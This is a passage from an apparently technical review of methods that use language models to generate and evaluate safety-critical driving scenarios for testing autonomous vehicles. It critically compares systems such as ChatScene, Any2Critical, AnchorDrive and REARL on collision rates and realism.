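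*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses the language model only to draft a specification in a formal language for conditions that hold over time. A type checker accepts or rejects the draft, other software computes the movements, and a monitor checks whether they meet the specification. Independent checks found 203 of the 204 scenarios accepted by the monitor valid. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 NHTSA crash types that public driving data can express.

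*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, also from the 2026 AAAI conference, is closer to Any2Critical. Its language model uses traffic regulations and accident records to identify which road user could become a threat, and the system then adds surrounding traffic to make the situation harder.

### What the collision rate measures

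The main competitor in Any2Critical's tests is *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024), an older system that retrieves program code. GPT-4 first generates a dangerous situation from its general knowledge, such as a car ahead that brakes suddenly as the ego vehicle approaches. It then splits the description into three parts: the other road user's behaviour, the road layout and the starting positions. For each part, the software retrieves the stored piece of Scenic code whose description is most similar, then joins the pieces into one program. The team built this library from Scenic's published examples and from pieces that GPT-4 wrote and people corrected.

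The program gives some values as ranges, such as a speed between 0 and 10. ChatScene runs each scenario 50 times on each route and adjusts the ranges after every ten runs. Each new range covers one standard deviation on either side of the average of the values that led to collisions. If the crashes happened at speeds of 6, 7, 8 and 9, the next runs would use speeds between about 6.4 and 8.6. ChatScene keeps the two collisions in which the ego vehicle drove worst overall out of the 50 runs.

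These selected scenes caused a collision in 83% of runs with three neural-network drivers in CARLA, against 68% for the best older method. The older methods' scenes had also gone through a selection. One of the three drivers used the same training algorithm as the driver in the selection runs, which probably helped. (Zhang and colleagues also used the scenes for training, which section 9 covers.)

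Any2Critical moved ChatScene and FWC (*From Words to Collisions*, a language-model generator from 2025) to MetaDrive and compared them with its own generator. It tested all three with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and with PPO and TD3, two neural networks that learned to drive by trial and error and are named after their training algorithms. The first row of the table gives the collision rates without a generated hazard.

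| Scenarios | IDM | PPO | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated hazard | 2% | 39% | 34% |
| ChatScene | 76% | 70% | 89% |
| FWC | 63% | 68% | 91% |
| Any2Critical | 100% | 77% | 92% |

The 100% collision rate against IDM probably follows from the method. The score suggests that IDM drove the ego vehicle during the repair loop. If so, every saved scenario had already ended in a crash with IDM driving. Such a loop can reach almost any collision rate if it runs long enough. If each attempt had a 30% chance of causing a crash, 83% of scenarios would have produced one after five attempts and 97% after ten. The rate would then reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the ideas.

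PPO and TD3 provide a better test, assuming that neither was part of the loop. The scenarios transfer to them, since both networks crash far more often with a generated hazard than without one. But both crash in more than a third of the runs even without a hazard, so they drive poorly and are easy to make crash. Any2Critical's lead is also small, at seven points over ChatScene with PPO and only one point over FWC with TD3. The one-point gap could easily arise by chance, even with 954 runs per method.

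Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes. The average collision rate was 90% for the full system, 79% without the crash database and 81% without the rules. The database helps, but the system still roughly matched ChatScene without it; ChatScene averaged 78% across the three drivers. Most of the collision rate must therefore come from the language model's general knowledge and the repair loop, but the team did not report results without the loop. They also did not replace the nine selected crash records with nine random ones, which would have shown whether the similarity formula matters.

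Removing the rules lowered the collision rate, which is odd because constraints normally make it harder to cause a crash. The team attributes this to the drivers noticing abnormal behaviour more easily. That explanation is hard to apply to IDM, which only follows a formula. Perhaps the reports of broken rules gave the language model more useful feedback between attempts.

Clearer evidence that real records help comes from a measure other than collisions. CrashSim, the generator by Peng and colleagues (section 4), matches each new scene to a real crash by type of interaction, context and pattern of movement. The team measured the share of the run-up to each collision taken up by an emergency response such as hard braking. This share was 32% in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes with retrieval and 12% in those without it. Retrieval thus closed half the gap to real behaviour, on a measure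 that a generator looking only for collisions is not designed to improve.

### One scenario from each cluster

Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, gave rare crashes extra weight. They used the reports that companies must send to NHTSA about crashes involving automated vehicles. Of the 2,295 records, 1,911 had a readable description of the crash. They then kept only the 235 crashes, about one in eight of those with readable descriptions, in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because the MetaDrive simulator can reproduce those easily. The simulator's limits therefore excluded far more crashes than missing information did.

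Each scenario template consists of the road type, each vehicle's movement and whether there was a work zone. Only 14 of the 25 permitted templates occurred in the records. One template, with both vehicles going straight at an intersection and no work zone, accounted for 104 of the 235 crashes. Nine crashes happened in work zones and one in a traffic circle.

Software then sorted the records into 20 clusters by their template and a numerical summary of their description. Each cluster produced one scenario, whether it contained many records or just one. Work zones therefore appear in 3 of the 20 scenarios although they make up only 4% of the records, and the traffic circle has its own scenario. The most common template accounts for 44% of the records but only 4 of the 20 scenarios. A rule that kept only the three most frequent templates would have dropped the work zones and the traffic circle.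 Even with clustering, 3 of the 14 templates are missing from the final set.

GPT-5.2 writes a description of a crash, converts the description into a file for MetaDrive, and adjusts the numbers after a trial run.

Parashar and Fan call the first task paraphrasing, but they prompt the model to write a new scenario, with the real records as examples. The prompt also excludes head-on collisions and crashes in which another car hits the ego vehicle from behind, because these would not test whether the ego vehicle brakes in time. A third of Any2Critical's scenarios are rear-end collisions, and any in which the ego vehicle is the car in front would not test this either.

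One cluster's records contained no information about what had happened, so the model invented a crash in which a car enters an intersection against the signal, accelerates briefly and then brakes hard in front of the ego vehicle. Accelerating and then braking is one of the three behaviours that the prompt lists for other cars, and it also appears in the traffic-circle crash. The invented crash therefore seems to be based more on the simulator's options than on any record.

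The pair regard this ability to fill gaps as an advantage, and an invented crash can be a useful test. But they prompt the model to write text that resembles a crash report, and many of the results include a partial date and an exact time of day. Anyone who found one in a scenario database could easily mistake it for a record of a real event.

At the second stage, 17 of the 20 scenarios matched their template. In two of the others, the second car moved in the wrong direction, and in the third, the model added a work zone. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Five of the model's crash descriptions contradict their own templates, such as by having the ego vehicle go straight when it should turn left. Only one of these five is among the three counted errors, and the other four scenarios cannot match both their template and their description.

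In the third stage, the model receives the smallest distance between the two cars in the trial run and tries to reduce it. Four scenarios had already ended in a collision and needed no tuning. Of the remaining 16, the distance shrank in 14, stayed the same in one and grew from 3.6 to 8.0 m in the other. The improvement was limited, since only one of the 16 tuned scenarios came below 2 m, the collision threshold in the prompt, and in ten the cars never came closer than 8 m.

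Many of the reductions may also be trivial. Eleven of the 16 final gaps are within 3 cm of a whole number of metres, such as 12.01 or 8.02 m. Distances that arise during a drive would rarely be so regular, but language models tend to produce round numbers for starting positions. The smallest gap in those scenarios was probably the one at the start. If so, the model mainly moved the cars closer together before they set off, despite a warning against this in the prompt.

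The four immediate collisions all took place in scenarios with traffic cones, including the one where the model had added a work zone by mistake. Parashar and Fan report that the IDM driver reacts less to cones than to vehicles and often hits the cones. This limitation of the driver model was already known (section 1), so the test found a real fault but not a new one. They also observed IDM braking early and moving unsteadily while the other car was still far away, which a count of collisions would miss.

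### Getting the scene to run

A language model's idea can be used for testing only once it becomes a file that the simulator accepts. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2024) worked on this step in *Realistic Corner Case Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Multimodal Large Language Model*, before most of the systems above existed. Their system, AutoScenario, takes one seed record at a time rather than searching a database. It keeps the features that made the situation risky and varies the rest, so a single picture can lead to ten different scenarios. A journal version appeared in December 2025.

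The seed record can be text, an image or a video. GPT-4 converts each type into a description of the road, fixed objects, road users and weather. The model judged distances in videos badly, so the team added code that uses pairs of frames and their depth maps to estimate how far the car has travelled.

The model uses this description to write a road network as a list of junctions and the roads between them, which tools from the SUMO simulator turn into a full map. If the location is known, the system can download the real roads from OpenStreetMap instead. In response to further prompts, the model places the vehicles, pedestrians and objects and writes the program that creates the scene in CARLA. A separate model, trained on traffic data, then controls the other vehicles.

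About 80% of attempts produced files that the simulators could use. The share fell to 20% without code examples and notes on the simulators' rules, and to 40% without instructions to reason step by step. When the model skipped the written description and went straight to the files, no attempts succeeded. The success rate was 87% for general scenes, 70% for intersections and 60% for construction zones, one of the hazards that caused Waymo's recalls.

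To test whether the scenarios were dangerous, the team ran 25 of them with a driver controlled by a language model and compared them with 25 runs on the same roads in which SUMO had placed the vehicles at random. There were five collisions in the AutoScenario runs and two in the random ones. If the two methods were equally dangerous, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 40% of the time. The other vehicles also followed different driving models in the two sets of runs, so even a clear difference might not have been due to AutoScenario's choice of scene. The team separately compared text descriptions of the original and simulated images, but that check belongs with the realism tests in section 7.

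Code examples still matter with much newer models. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 123 written scenarios, 47 from NHTSA's crash and pre-crash material and most of the others from United Nations vehicle regulations. Without examples or notes on Scenic's syntax, the model produced no programs that ran.

Chat2Scenic writes a program in stages: first the settings and the road, then the ego vehicle, then each other object, and finally the conditions for starting and stopping. At every stage, the model receives the code written so far and the three most similar pieces from a library. Unlike ChatScene, it uses the retrieved pieces as examples and writes new code. The three systems in the comparison all used the same language model:

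| System | Programs that ran | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76% | 58% |
| ChatScene | 30% | 11% |
| NL2Scenic, which writes the whole program at once | 16% | 11% |

Overall accuracy is the share of programs that ran, multiplied by a human evaluator's score for how well those programs matched their descriptions. ChatScene probably scored low because its library is fixed. It can only combine behaviours for which it has code, and many of these scenarios need behaviours that it lacks.

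Only 57% of programs ran when the prompt also included retrieved passages from Scenic's documentation and the regulations, compared with 76% without them. Examples of working code evidently helped the model more than explanations of the language.

The remaining errors also affect the most important part of the test, the vehicles, pedestrians and other objects that create the risk. Among the Chat2Scenic programs that ran, these scored only 58%, compared with 91% for roads and 96% for weather and lighting. Since only 76% of programs ran, the system got these objects right for roughly 44% of the descriptions.

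### Using the driver's own crashes

Crash reports mostly describe human drivers' mistakes, which may differ from those of a particular automated system (section 2). In *DriveGen*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the language model examples of failures by the automated system being tested. They first ran that system in ordinary simulated traffic and collected its collisions. They then used software to identify the relative speeds, directions and manoeuvres most often involved.

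These findings go into a vision-language model's prompt together with pictures of the collisions. The model also receives an overhead view of a new scene, with numbered points that each of the other vehicles could drive to. It selects the points most likely to make the tested driver fail. A separate program trained on human driving calculates the paths to those points, so the language model only has to choose the destinations. A final check rejects any paths that break traffic rules, hit other vehicles or require impossible movements.

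IDM's collision rate rose from 7% on recorded traffic to 25% on 1,000 generated cases. The 25% is better evidence than Any2Critical's 100%, because nobody kept repairing the new cases until they produced a crash. The collision rates of two neural-network drivers rose from 15% to 28% and from 18% to 39%. An older method, DiffScene, did slightly better against the second driver, at 41%, but it needed 5.7 hours of extra training on a graphics processor to adapt to the drivers, whereas DriveGen only needs a new prompt.

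Most of the cases generated for IDM involved traffic approaching in the next lane, which IDM does not respond to. DriveGen had therefore found a real weakness and produced many more examples of it. This helps engineers fix a known fault, but the prompt can only contain failures that have already occurred. If a driving model had never encountered a flooded road in simulation, its history would contain no such crash, and nothing in the prompt would lead DriveGen to suggest one.

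## Making simulated road users behave believably

DriveGen's language model only picks destinations and leaves the paths to another program (section 5), because language models are much better at describing a hazard than at working out how cars would move through it. Any2Critical lets its model set positions and speeds, then checks the resulting behaviour against rules. Other systems limit the model to editing a recorded path, giving commands such as "change lanes", or placing a few points for a second model to connect.

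### Why a good description can lead to bad motion

*GAPL* (2026), which uses language models to plan a car's path, identifies two weaknesses: limited numerical precision and plans that sound plausible but are physically inconsistent.

Small rounding errors in position can cause large errors in acceleration. Suppose a model writes ten positions per second and rounds each to the nearest 10 cm. The path looks fine on a map, but a simulator calculates acceleration from three consecutive positions and divides by the square of the time step, so rounding alone can shift the result by up to 20 m/s², about twice what tyres can deliver. A plan can also fail without any rounding. A van that "pulls out just as the cyclist arrives" sounds plausible, but the distances the model has chosen may leave the van half a second to cross a lane.

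In *K-Gen*, Mu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much training helps. They had a small open vision-language model generate five seconds of movement for up to eight road users in recorded Waymo scenes. The model wrote a few key points per road user, and software joined them with straight lines. Without special training, the paths were 9.9 m from the real ones on average, and the collision rate was 50%. After training on recorded driving, the error fell to 1.1 m and the collision rate to 0.7%. Much of the original problem was therefore a lack of training, and a larger model might have performed better without it. But the trained model still produced some physically impossible points, even where its written reasoning was correct. A second network that corrects the paths reduced the error to 0.93 m.

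### Rewriting a recorded path

LLMScenario, an early method from 2024, used GPT-4 to turn highD motorway traffic into dangerous scenarios. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, the model built the new paths step by step.

The survey's two lead authors also worked on *From Words to Collisions* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that changes a single vehicle's path. The paper first tests whether language models can understand a recorded scene. Gemini 1.5 Pro received 100 scenarios with a collision and 100 without. When the prompt listed everyone's position in map coordinates, the model recognised only 12 of the collisions. When software restated the scene from the ego vehicle's point of view, for instance by saying that another car was approaching from the front, it recognised 96, but it also reported collisions in 20 of the harmless scenarios. GPT-4o and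 DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern. Newer models would probably handle raw coordinates better, but the relative description takes almost no effort to produce.

To generate a scenario, software calculates the time-to-collision and smallest distance for each road user near the ego vehicle. The language model uses these figures to rate each road user's risk from 5 (very low) to 0 (a collision), and picks a vehicle within 30 m ahead or to the side as the "ego-attacker". The model then receives that vehicle's recorded path as text and writes several replacement paths. It rates the risk of these too, and the system keeps the riskiest.

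This method preserves the real road and most of the real traffic, but its selection step is a weakness because it rewards only risk. A car that jumps sideways into the ego vehicle's lane would score very well. The published evidence is also limited. Gao and colleagues had more than 4,700 safe scenarios to choose from, but they show only one scene, from Antwerp, in which a safe drive becomes a collision. They give no success rate or measurements of how the attacker moved. Any2Critical's later comparison found high collision rates for the method (section 5), but those don't show that the driving was believable.

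### Anchor points for a second model

*AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the crash and then a different kind of model to redo the driving. The user writes an instruction, such as to make another car cut in and cause a rear-end collision. Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the traffic state and a screenshot to set the accelerations of both the ego vehicle and the attacker for 0.4 seconds at a time. A language model with a second prompt checks each plan and sends it back if it brings the crash no closer, or if a car would leave the road or hit a bystander. The other vehicles repeat their recorded paths.

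The language model's attempt usually produces the right crash, but the driving is jerky, so the model reads the record of that attempt and extracts up to ten anchor points per vehicle. Each point gives a position and a time for a moment such as the start of the lane change or the approach to the collision. The model may shift a point slightly if the original was implausible.

The second model is a diffusion model, a neural network that has learned to remove random noise from recorded highD paths. It starts from pure noise and produces new paths for all the vehicles in 50 steps. At each step, software nudges the paths to reduce a penalty:

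J = λ₁ · J_anchor + λ₂ · J_avoid + λ₃ · J_boundary, where J_anchor = Σ |p(tᵢ) − pᵢ|²

Here pᵢ is an anchor and p(tᵢ) is the vehicle's position at that anchor's time. The distance between them is squared, so missing an anchor by 2 m adds four times the penalty of missing it by 1 m. J_avoid grows when vehicles outside the planned crash come too close to others, and J_boundary grows when any road user leaves the road. The weights λ set how much each term counts. Between anchors, the diffusion model can smooth out the braking or bring a car back into its lane.

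Jiang and colleagues compared AnchorDrive with their own versions of LLMScenario and of LD-Scene, in which the language model writes the penalty function for a diffusion model. The results, all on highD, make a useful comparison of output types:

| What the language model writes | Requested crash achieved | Ego or attacker left the road | Ego or attacker hit a bystander | Distance from real motion |
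|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed versions of whole paths (LLMScenario) | 78% | 14% | 23% | 7.64 |
| Accelerations, with checks (AnchorDrive, first stage only) | 85% | 5% | 6% | 2.43 |
| Accelerations, then anchors (full AnchorDrive) | 81% | 2% | 0% | 1.15 |
| A penalty function (LD-Scene) | 55% | 6% | 2% | 0.72 |

The last column is the mean of two Wasserstein distances, one for speed and one for acceleration. To compute each, software sorts the simulated and recorded values from lowest to highest, pairs them in order and averages the differences. If speed accounted for all of the distance for the full version of AnchorDrive, its simulated speeds would be off by 2.3 m/s on average. For LLMScenario, they would be off by 15 m/s, or 55 km/h.

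Adding anchors lowers AnchorDrive's control by four points but halves its distance from real motion, which seems a worthwhile trade-off. LD-Scene's motion is even closer to the recordings, but it fails to produce the requested crash almost half the time. A distance of zero would not be ideal, because highD consists almost entirely of ordinary driving, and a car that causes a crash should brake or steer differently from most of the cars in it.

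AnchorDrive's crashes also depend on the ego vehicle following its script. In one published example, the attacker brakes while changing lanes in front of the ego vehicle. The anchors then place it about 10 m ahead, measured between matching points on the two cars. Over the next 2.9 seconds, the attacker averages 23.2 m/s while the ego vehicle continues at 24.8 m/s, until only about a car's length separates those points. Almost any driver would have braked at the roughly 1.1 m/s² needed from the start of that period to end it with the same 10 m gap.

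AnchorDrive's collision rate of 86% measures how well the script works, since no driving system took part. If a driving system controls the ego vehicle, the attacker still follows its finished path whatever the system does, as in log replay. The diffusion model can make bystanders slow down for the scripted crash, but they also can't react to a manoeuvre that the driving system makes later.

### Agents that follow instructions during the simulation

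*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) presents SemanticPlan, a benchmark in which the language model can keep running while the scenario unfolds. The benchmark adds people, animals and vehicles to recorded scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset for testing planners. It has more than 230 scenarios of more than 50 types. Examples include a pedestrian chasing a hat into the road, workers moving cones, villagers drying crops on half the carriageway, and drivers standing in the lane talking after a minor crash.

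People designed all of these events. Annotators listed about 80 types from their own driving experience and dropped those that depend mainly on appearance, such as potholes and snow. They wrote instructions for every agent, placed the agents in the scenes by hand, and revised the instructions until the simulated behaviour matched what they intended. The language model carries out the events, but adding a new type still takes human work.

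Each agent queries Qwen3.6-27B, an open vision-language model, every two seconds. The prompt contains the agent's role, a description and picture of its surroundings, the outcome of its last action and the earlier conversation. If the agent is a person, the model fills in a short form with a direction, a speed of up to 4 m/s and sometimes an action such as picking up a parcel. It writes the direction as a mix of W, A, S and D, the movement keys in many computer games. For example, W and D in a ratio of 3 to 1 means walking about 18 degrees to the right of straight ahead.

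Another network then turns the direction and speed into a two-second path. It uses flow matching, a technique related to diffusion, and was trained on about 1.4 million recorded pedestrian paths. On held-out recordings, its paths were 15 cm from the real ones on average.

Gu and colleagues tested the division of labour on ten scenario types whose outcome software can check, such as whether someone boarded a vehicle or moved a cone. The agents succeeded in 88.9% of runs with the path generator and 79.2% when the language model wrote the future positions itself. Smaller language models did worse, at 70.8% and 65.3%. All four figures are consistent with 72 runs each, which would mean 64 successes with the path generator and 57 without it, a gap that could be due to chance.

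The movement statistics show a clearer difference, though it is harder to interpret:

| Source of pedestrian paths | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Share of movement straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan recordings | 0.97 | 2.96 | 42% |
| Language model writes positions | 1.86 | 0.90 | 74% |
| Language model and path generator | 2.04 | 2.90 | 54% |

People walked too straight when the language model wrote their positions, and the generator partly corrected this. The pedestrians it generates also have almost the same acceleration as those in the recordings. But 3 m/s² is strangely high for people moving at 1 m/s, since it would take a walker from standstill to full speed in a third of a second. At ten samples per second, random errors of about a centimetre in the recorded positions would be enough to produce this figure. The generator has probably learned to copy the jitter in nuPlan's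 tracking along with real changes of pace. The agents' higher speed is less worrying because many of their instructions require them to run.

For vehicles, the type of output made a much larger difference:

| What the model writes for a vehicle | No-collision score | Staying on drivable road |
|---|---|---|
| Future positions | 0.285 | 0.442 |
| Direct low-level control | 0.507 | 0.697 |
| High-level commands | 0.905 | 0.956 |

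With high-level commands, the model writes instructions such as "change lanes to the left within 4 seconds". A route planner works out the path, and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the speed. If there is no suitable lane, the simulator rejects the command and returns the reason. Most of the safety comes from this conventional software.

The command list also limits the hazards the model can create. The model cannot command braking or acceleration above 3 m/s², so it cannot make a car brake as hard as a frightened driver would. It cannot revise a command between queries. A pedestrian running at 4 m/s covers 8 m in two seconds, enough to cross two lanes before the model receives new information about the approaching car.

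Gu and colleagues ran eight planners on the collision-prone scenarios without training them on the benchmark. A run scores zero for safety if the ego vehicle causes a collision, and otherwise loses points for leaving the drivable area. The overall score multiplies safety by progress along the route and averages the result over all runs. These are six of the eight:

| Planner | Progress | Safety | Overall |
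|---|---|---|---|
| PDM Hybrid | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
| PDM Closed | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| PLUTO | 0.924 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
| IDM | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| Diffusion Planner | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |
| UrbanDriver | 0.890 | 0.301 | 0.242 |

The best planner scored only 0.651. PDM Closed, which follows hand-written rules, did nearly as well, while some of the learned planners made good progress by driving into dangerous situations. It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall the added agents caused without scores for the same scenes without them.

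These scores also come from replay, because live agents are slow. Evaluating IDM took 15.1 hours on the part of the benchmark that uses live agents, compared with 1.5 hours on the collision-prone part. For the collision-prone part, Gu and colleagues generated three versions of each scenario in advance and played the same agent paths to every planner. A pedestrian in these tests therefore does not step back when a car fails to slow down, which is the problem that instruction-following agents should solve. Counting only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault removes some of the unfair cases, but probably not all.

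The live part tests whether a car responds sensibly to people's actions, such as a police officer's signal or a crowd that will move only if the car honks. IDM alone scored 0.353. Adding a language model that could change lanes and honk raised the score to 0.389, but letting the model also order a stop lowered it to 0.309 because the car waited too often. These planners received short texts such as "waving to stop a car", so they did not have to recognise the gesture from a camera image.

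### Keeping the surrounding traffic realistic

Even a realistic hazard needs ordinary traffic around it, and simulated traffic tends to drift away from how real traffic behaves. *REARL* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) uses recorded traffic to correct this drift as the simulation runs.

The researchers cut highD into 741 one-minute scenarios with at least ten vehicles present throughout. Software sorted the vehicles' paths into three groups by speed, position and spacing, then sorted the scenarios into 15 clusters by their mix of path groups. The central scenario of each cluster serves as a reference. While ten simulated cars drive along a four-lane motorway, the software finds the reference with the most similar spacing and compares its distribution of speeds over the past five seconds and mean distance between pairs of cars with those of the simulation.

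The simulated cars follow IDM and MOBIL, a standard rule for lane changes, unless their speeds or spacings differ too much from the reference. A language model then takes over, using the reference speeds and spacings to pick an action for the car, such as changing lanes, from a fixed list. The threshold for spacing is an error of about 20%. Traffic under the standard rules exceeded that in 95% of the comparisons used to set the threshold, so the language model is presumably in charge most of the time.

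| Method | Speed distance | Spacing error | Time gap to the car ahead | Lane changes per car per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM and MOBIL | 0.3460 | 0.8978 | 7.7 s | 0.5 |
| CRITICAL, which adjusts only the starting conditions | 0.3277 | 2.0523 | 7.2 s | 34 |
| REARL with Qwen3 32B (default) | 0.3067 | 0.8371 | 22.9 s | 4.2 |
| REARL with DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.2562 | 0.8600 | 16.3 s | 3.7 |
| REARL with GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.3131 | 1.2099 | 14.2 s | 3.7 |

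The speed distance is a Hellinger distance. Software divides speeds from 5 to 32 m/s into eight bands and compares the share of real cars in each band, Qᵢ, with the share of simulated cars, Pᵢ:

H = √(Σ (√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)²) / √2

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If half the real cars were in a slow band and half in a fast one, REARL's distance of 0.3067 would correspond to a simulation with 88% of its cars in the fast band. The standard rules' distance of 0.3460 would correspond to 92%. REARL's distance is about a tenth smaller than that of the standard rules.

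Some of the remaining difference may be unavoidable, because with only ten cars spread over eight bands, two real minutes of similar traffic would also differ. Bi and colleagues do not report by how much, so it is unclear how close to zero a perfect simulator could get.

The spacing error is easier to judge, and it is very large. A value of 0.8371 means that the simulated spacing differs from the real spacing by 84% on average, as if cars that were really 100 m apart were simulated 184 m or 16 m apart. (The published formula divides by the simulated spacing instead of the real one, which changes the example but not the conclusion.) REARL reduced the error by only about 7% compared with the standard rules, and with GLM-4.7-Flash the error grew. In a separate test on 15 scenarios, a small change in one threshold moved the spacing error from 0.90 to 1.35, so an improvement of 0.06 may not mean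 much.

Part of the error may come from the comparison itself. highD's drone filmed stretches of road about 410 m long, so two recorded cars can never be further apart than that. Simulated cars have no such limit. If one drives 5 m/s faster than the car behind it, the gap between them grows by 300 m in a minute. This could explain why the spacing error grew over time with every method.

Bi and colleagues interpret REARL's longer time gaps as more cautious driving and its lane-change rate as more natural than the very low rate under the standard rules. They give no highD values for either measure, and both interpretations are doubtful. REARL's four lane changes per minute would be restless driving on any motorway, whereas the standard rules' rate of one every two minutes seems quite normal.

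REARL is also slow, taking 86 seconds for ten decisions, compared with less than a millisecond for the rules. That might be acceptable if it produced better traffic, but its average time gap of 22.9 seconds puts the next car about 570 m ahead at 25 m/s. A few huge gaps may be inflating that average. Even so, hazards that depend on dense traffic, such as a car forced to cut in for lack of space, would rarely arise on such an empty road.

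## Checking whether a generated scenario is realistic

Checking a generated scenario involves four separate questions: whether it runs, whether it matches the record or request it came from, whether it could happen on a real road, and whether it is new. A scenario can pass one of these checks and fail another, so a single realism score can hide failures. For example, REARL's sparse motorway ran without errors in its simulator but probably bore little resemblance to real traffic.

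Practitioners interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) complained that they had no criteria for judging realism. They also found it hard to judge whether a scenario was relevant to the system under test, even one as simple as a car cutting in from behind. Researchers have since proposed many measures but have seldom tested them on scenarios already known to be good or bad.

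### Does it run?

The easiest question is whether the file loads, because the simulator either accepts it or rejects it. Lu and colleagues traced most of AutoScenario's failed runs (section 5) to formatting errors, such as stray "#" characters in the road files and vehicle names in which the model had repeated part of the name. Ordinary software could probably repair many of these errors, which are unrelated to the quality of the scenario idea. A file that loads may still contain the wrong cars in the wrong places.

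A scenario that runs today may also stop running later. DeepScenario is a public collection of more than 33,000 three-second scenarios built with a simulator called SVL. LG stopped developing SVL and shut down its servers in 2022. To examine the collection's 1,050 collisions in *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi had to redraw them from the stored files. In 122 cases the drawings showed no contact between the vehicles. The files record positions only every half second, so a collision could fall between two records or after the last one.

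### Does it match its source or the request?

When a scene is generated from a text request, people can check it against the request item by item. AutoScenario produced the right type of scene every time. It got the number and colour of vehicles right in 90% of general scenes, but only 65% of intersections and 67% of construction zones. These details are easy to check, but a car of the right colour can still be in the wrong lane. TRACE's acceptance test for reconstructed crashes (section 4) is more useful here because it checks where and how the vehicles collide.

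Lu and colleagues automatically compared scenarios based on photographs with the original photos. A vision-language model describes the photo and the simulated scene, which it views once from the ego vehicle's position and once from above. Another model turns each description into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Any2Critical uses the same measure to match crash records to a scene (section 5).

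| Part of the description | Ego vehicle's view | View from above |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Road network | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Road users | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Static objects | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Vehicle behaviour | 0.93 | 0.86 |

These apparently high scores mean little without scores for mismatched pairs of scenes to compare them with. Even unrelated descriptions will be fairly similar, because they all describe streets and the same model wrote them to the same pattern.

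Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025), in *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation*, report figures that suggest how large this effect can be. In all their experiments, the similarity between two driving descriptions never fell below 0.7. They also paired each of ten real street scenes with the least similar scene in the set. The average similarity of these pairs was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on which part of the description they compared. AutoScenario's matched pairs scored about the same. The two teams used different embedding models, so the scores are not directly comparable, but two different streets could plausibly score 0.93.

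A fairer test would also compare each photo with the scenes generated from other photos. A score of 0.93 would be strong evidence of a match if those mismatched pairs averaged 0.75, but weak evidence if they averaged 0.90.

Even then, the method would miss some important errors. "A car cuts in from the left" and "a car cuts in from the right" share nearly all their words and would probably have very similar embeddings. Worse, if the vision-language model fails to detect a cyclist in the photo, the generator will not include one, so neither description will mention a cyclist and the score will stay high.

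### Could it happen?

The easiest way to check plausibility is to test whether the motion is physically possible. A car that takes a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 20 m/s on a bend of 20 m radius, that is 20 m/s², far more than tyres can provide, so software can reject the path. But the check depends on the simulator's physics. DeepScenario's first author told Song and colleagues that SVL sometimes threw vehicles into the air after a collision. Behaviour that is physically possible but senseless also passes the check, such as a driver waiting at a junction until the ego vehicle is close and then pulling out.

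Comparing generated movements with recorded ones can reveal some of this. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (2023) compared them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Its scenarios were more plausible than those of three earlier methods by this measure and several others, and they caused more collisions. However, a driver about to crash should not behave like the ordinary drivers in most recordings (section 6), so comparing generated crashes with real ones makes more sense.

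### Simulated and reported collisions compared

Song and colleagues compared 1,049 simulated collisions from DeepScenario with 282 autonomous-mode collisions that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles between April 2018 and June 2023. In DeepScenario, Baidu's Apollo software drove around a simulated San Francisco while other software searched for dangerous situations. The team compared the five attributes that they could extract from both sources: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

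| Share of collisions | California | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5% | 49% |
| On a wet road | 6% | 49% |
| In the dark, with street lights | 33% | 50% |
| With unusual road conditions | 3% | 0% |
| Rear-end | 63% | 41% |
| Sideswipe | 17% | 35% |
| Head-on | 4% | 1% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10% |

To match California's figures, about 44% of the simulated collisions would need different weather and about 29% would need to be of a different type. Some of these differences arise because DeepScenario has no roadworks, cyclists or animals and uses rain and clear weather equally often. But the collisions were also split almost equally between rain and clear weather, and between day and night. Apparently neither rain nor darkness made Apollo much more likely to crash, which casts doubt on how well the simulator represented them.

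California's reports are also a skewed standard, because they depend on when and where companies tested their cars. It rained on about 19% of days in San Francisco in 2023, yet only 5% of the reported collisions happened in rain, perhaps because companies tested less on those days. In many of the rear-end collisions, a human driver probably ran into the test car, so a generator meant to find the test car's own faults need not produce the same share of rear-end collisions.

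The team's second measure gave a more favourable result. They turned each collision into a row of zeros and ones and measured the distances between rows. Removing duplicates left 24 simulated collisions and 40 real ones, and 17 of the 24 exactly matched a real one from California. The simulated collision furthest from any real one was 1.07 from its nearest neighbour, compared with 1.40 for the most isolated real collision. Song and colleagues concluded that the two sets are similar despite their different distributions.

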